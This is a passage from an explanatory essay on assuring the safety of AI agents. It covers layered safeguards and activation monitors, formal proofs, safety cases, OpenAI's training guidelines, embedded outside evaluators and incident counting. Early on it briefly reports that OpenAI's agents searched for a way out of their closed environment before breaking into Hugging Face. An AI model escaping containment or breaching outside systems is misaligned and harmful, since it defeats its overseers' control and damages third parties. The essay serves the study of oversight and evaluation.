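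For the assistant, a backup could be a short program that blocks any email sent outside the company with a payroll file attached. The program is simple enough to check thoroughly, and its faults are probably largely unrelated to the model's. But it wouldn't stop the assistant from typing the salaries into the body of a letter, so the calculation applies only to leaks by attachment.

Many safeguards around AI agents are far more complicated than that. Help Net Security describes an OpenAI system in which classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. This adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. Such a monitor may well catch failures that a simple filter would miss, but nobody could be 99% sure that it has no faults, and it may tend to fail on the same inputs as the model.

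When an agent works to get past its safeguards, the chance that two layers both fail is much higher than the product of their separate failure rates. OpenAI's agents searched for a way out of their closed environment before they broke into Hugging Face, whereas Sizewell's main system didn't search for weaknesses in its backup. OpenAI says the incident showed why it should not rely on such environments alone, and it now combines several layers of protection. More layers should help, but multiplying their failure rates would overstate the benefit.

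### What a formal proof can cover

A formal proof shows by logic that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, so it doesn't require a random sample or a list of likely tasks. An engineer might prove that the employer's filter blocks every message that has a file from the payroll folder attached and is addressed to someone outside the company. If the proof is right, the filter will block all such messages, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

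Littlewood gives three reasons for caution about proofs. People and proof-checking software make mistakes, and a wrong proof gives no information about how often the program fails. Large and complicated programs are also hard to prove anything about. At Sizewell B, an unusually extensive analysis failed on some of the more complex parts of the main system's code. Finally, the specification may not express what people wanted. The filter might meet its specification and still let through a copy of the payroll file saved in another folder.

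The specification is probably the bigger obstacle for general AI. Even if engineers could prove things about a very large neural network, they would still need a precise statement of what it means to do office work well or never to deceive a client, and nobody has one. Proof is more promising for the simple parts around a model, such as the rules that control which files it can open.

### How a safety case fits the evidence together

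*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It breaks a main claim down into smaller claims until each rests on evidence, with an argument explaining why the evidence supports it. For the employer's assistant, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe for writing letters in her office. The rest of the case could look like this.

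| Smaller claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant rarely tries to send payroll files out | 30,000 trials without an attempt | The test tasks were a random sample of the office's letters |
| The filter stops it if it tries | A formal proof | The specification covers every way to attach a file |
| Staff would notice a leak | Exercises with planted leaks | The planted leaks resemble real ones |
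| These claims remain true | A log of changes | Any update to the model triggers new tests |

Most of the disagreements will be about the right-hand column. A critic who accepts the 30,000 trials can still point out that the sample came from last year's letters. The structure also shows how doubts add up. If the main claim requires all four smaller claims, and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all four are true may be as low as 80%.

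*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposes safety cases as one way to do so. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

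The guidelines cover three technical areas: training the model to behave well, containing it, and monitoring it. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* also describes the procedure. A team member who didn't write the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The company should also be ready to pause all affected runs if someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw.

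This last rule is particularly sensible because a safety case can stop being true. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to training by reinforcement learning, not to the use of a model inside or outside the company. OpenAI said in November that its new processes included safety cases.

thezvi calls the guidelines far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the habit of enumerating risks, since a list can leave out the danger that matters. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. That seems right for anyone who wants to estimate risk, because blocked attempts are much more common than successful ones and show how often the last safeguard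 is all that prevents harm.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, think the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI need rethinking. Littlewood's older criticism of aircraft software standards suggests one reason. He accepts that good engineering practice is necessary for very reliable software, but finds no evidence that it is sufficient. Few people have measured how reliable the software from a given process is, and even a good average wouldn't guarantee that the next program is as good. Vetoes, dissents and dataset reviews are also evidence about the process. They make a safe model more likely, but nobody yet knows by how much.

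A developer also has to decide when it needs a new safety case. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common standards under which companies would show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore gain dangerous abilities without passing a level defined mainly by perplexity. Outsiders also can't verify the perplexity values that OpenAI has published, because they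 come from its internal code.

### Evaluators inside the companies

If only the author of a safety case has checked it, readers still have to trust the author. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access to its models, records and staff. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in mid-September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have.

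Later that month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November.

| Organisation | What it will examine |
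|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

These subjects are well chosen. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, and Transluce will look for gaps in the tests themselves. Both will help show how likely an assessment that finds no problems is to be wrong. But thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

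Most of the criticism concerns access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks and each need OpenAI's approval, and they can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to OpenAI's admission that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. Three former OpenAI safety researchers consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise.

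OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request official statements about what they have learned informally. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company adds that assessors will see some of the same resources as its own researchers, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems.

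The agreements also let the evaluators disclose what they couldn't see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, says that Apollo is allowed to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version of Transluce's findings. Such disclosures at least let readers judge how much to trust a report that finds no problems.

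Evaluators would learn more if they could choose records at random. If an evaluator draws 3,000 transcripts at random from all the runs in a year and finds no serious misbehaviour, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 contains misbehaviour of a kind she would recognise. She could not say this after reading 100,000 transcripts that the company had picked. The right to draw a random sample may therefore be more useful than a much longer stay at the company.

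### Who pays and who decides

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, and the two companies already had a separate business promoting Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for funding, access and reporting are unsettled, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture pointed to press releases that don't address the possible conflict of interest.

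An evaluator that refuses payment from AI companies can still depend on them in other ways. METR has disclosed that it relies on companies for access to unreleased models and free computing, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its work on Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text. Completely unconnected experts may also be hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the systems assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

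Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AI companies will be able to set the terms as long as outside evaluation is voluntary, and wants the law to require it. OpenAI agrees at least on the general principle. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks on the company's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. A legal duty would make it harder for a company to refuse an evaluator, but its value would depend on whether it also covers access, time and the right to publish.

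### Learning from incidents after release

Evaluators can also use reports of real failures, which are valuable because they don't depend on anyone having anticipated the failure. OpenAI's guidelines include investigating serious incidents in training, promptly notifying the outsiders affected, and publishing the findings.

Counts of incident reports are hard to interpret. If people notice half of all incidents and companies report half of those, 80 reports mean about 320 incidents. A rise to 160 reports could mean that the models got worse, or only that companies had started reporting every incident people noticed. Eighty reports from a million runs would also imply a much higher risk than 80 from a billion, so companies should publish the number of runs as well.

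Investigators may not be able to read all the evidence themselves. The three outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. An evaluator can estimate how many harmful transcripts the agents missed by reading a random sample of those they marked as harmless.

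Chen and colleagues recommend involving more disciplines in evaluating agents and letting evaluators choose their own questions. A result deserves more confidence when evaluators using different methods reach it, and disagreement between them may expose a vague definition. They say real independence requires money, access to models, freedom from retaliation and the ability to publish. They also want organisations that use AI agents to share what they learn in practice, and public bodies to evaluate their own systems continuously from the first day.

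The employer could do this in her own office by checking 300 of the assistant's letters each month, chosen at random. If she finds no serious errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of that month's letters contain one. The sample won't detect a failure that happens once in a million tasks, but several months of samples would show whether the assistant, or the way her staff use it, was getting noticeably worse.
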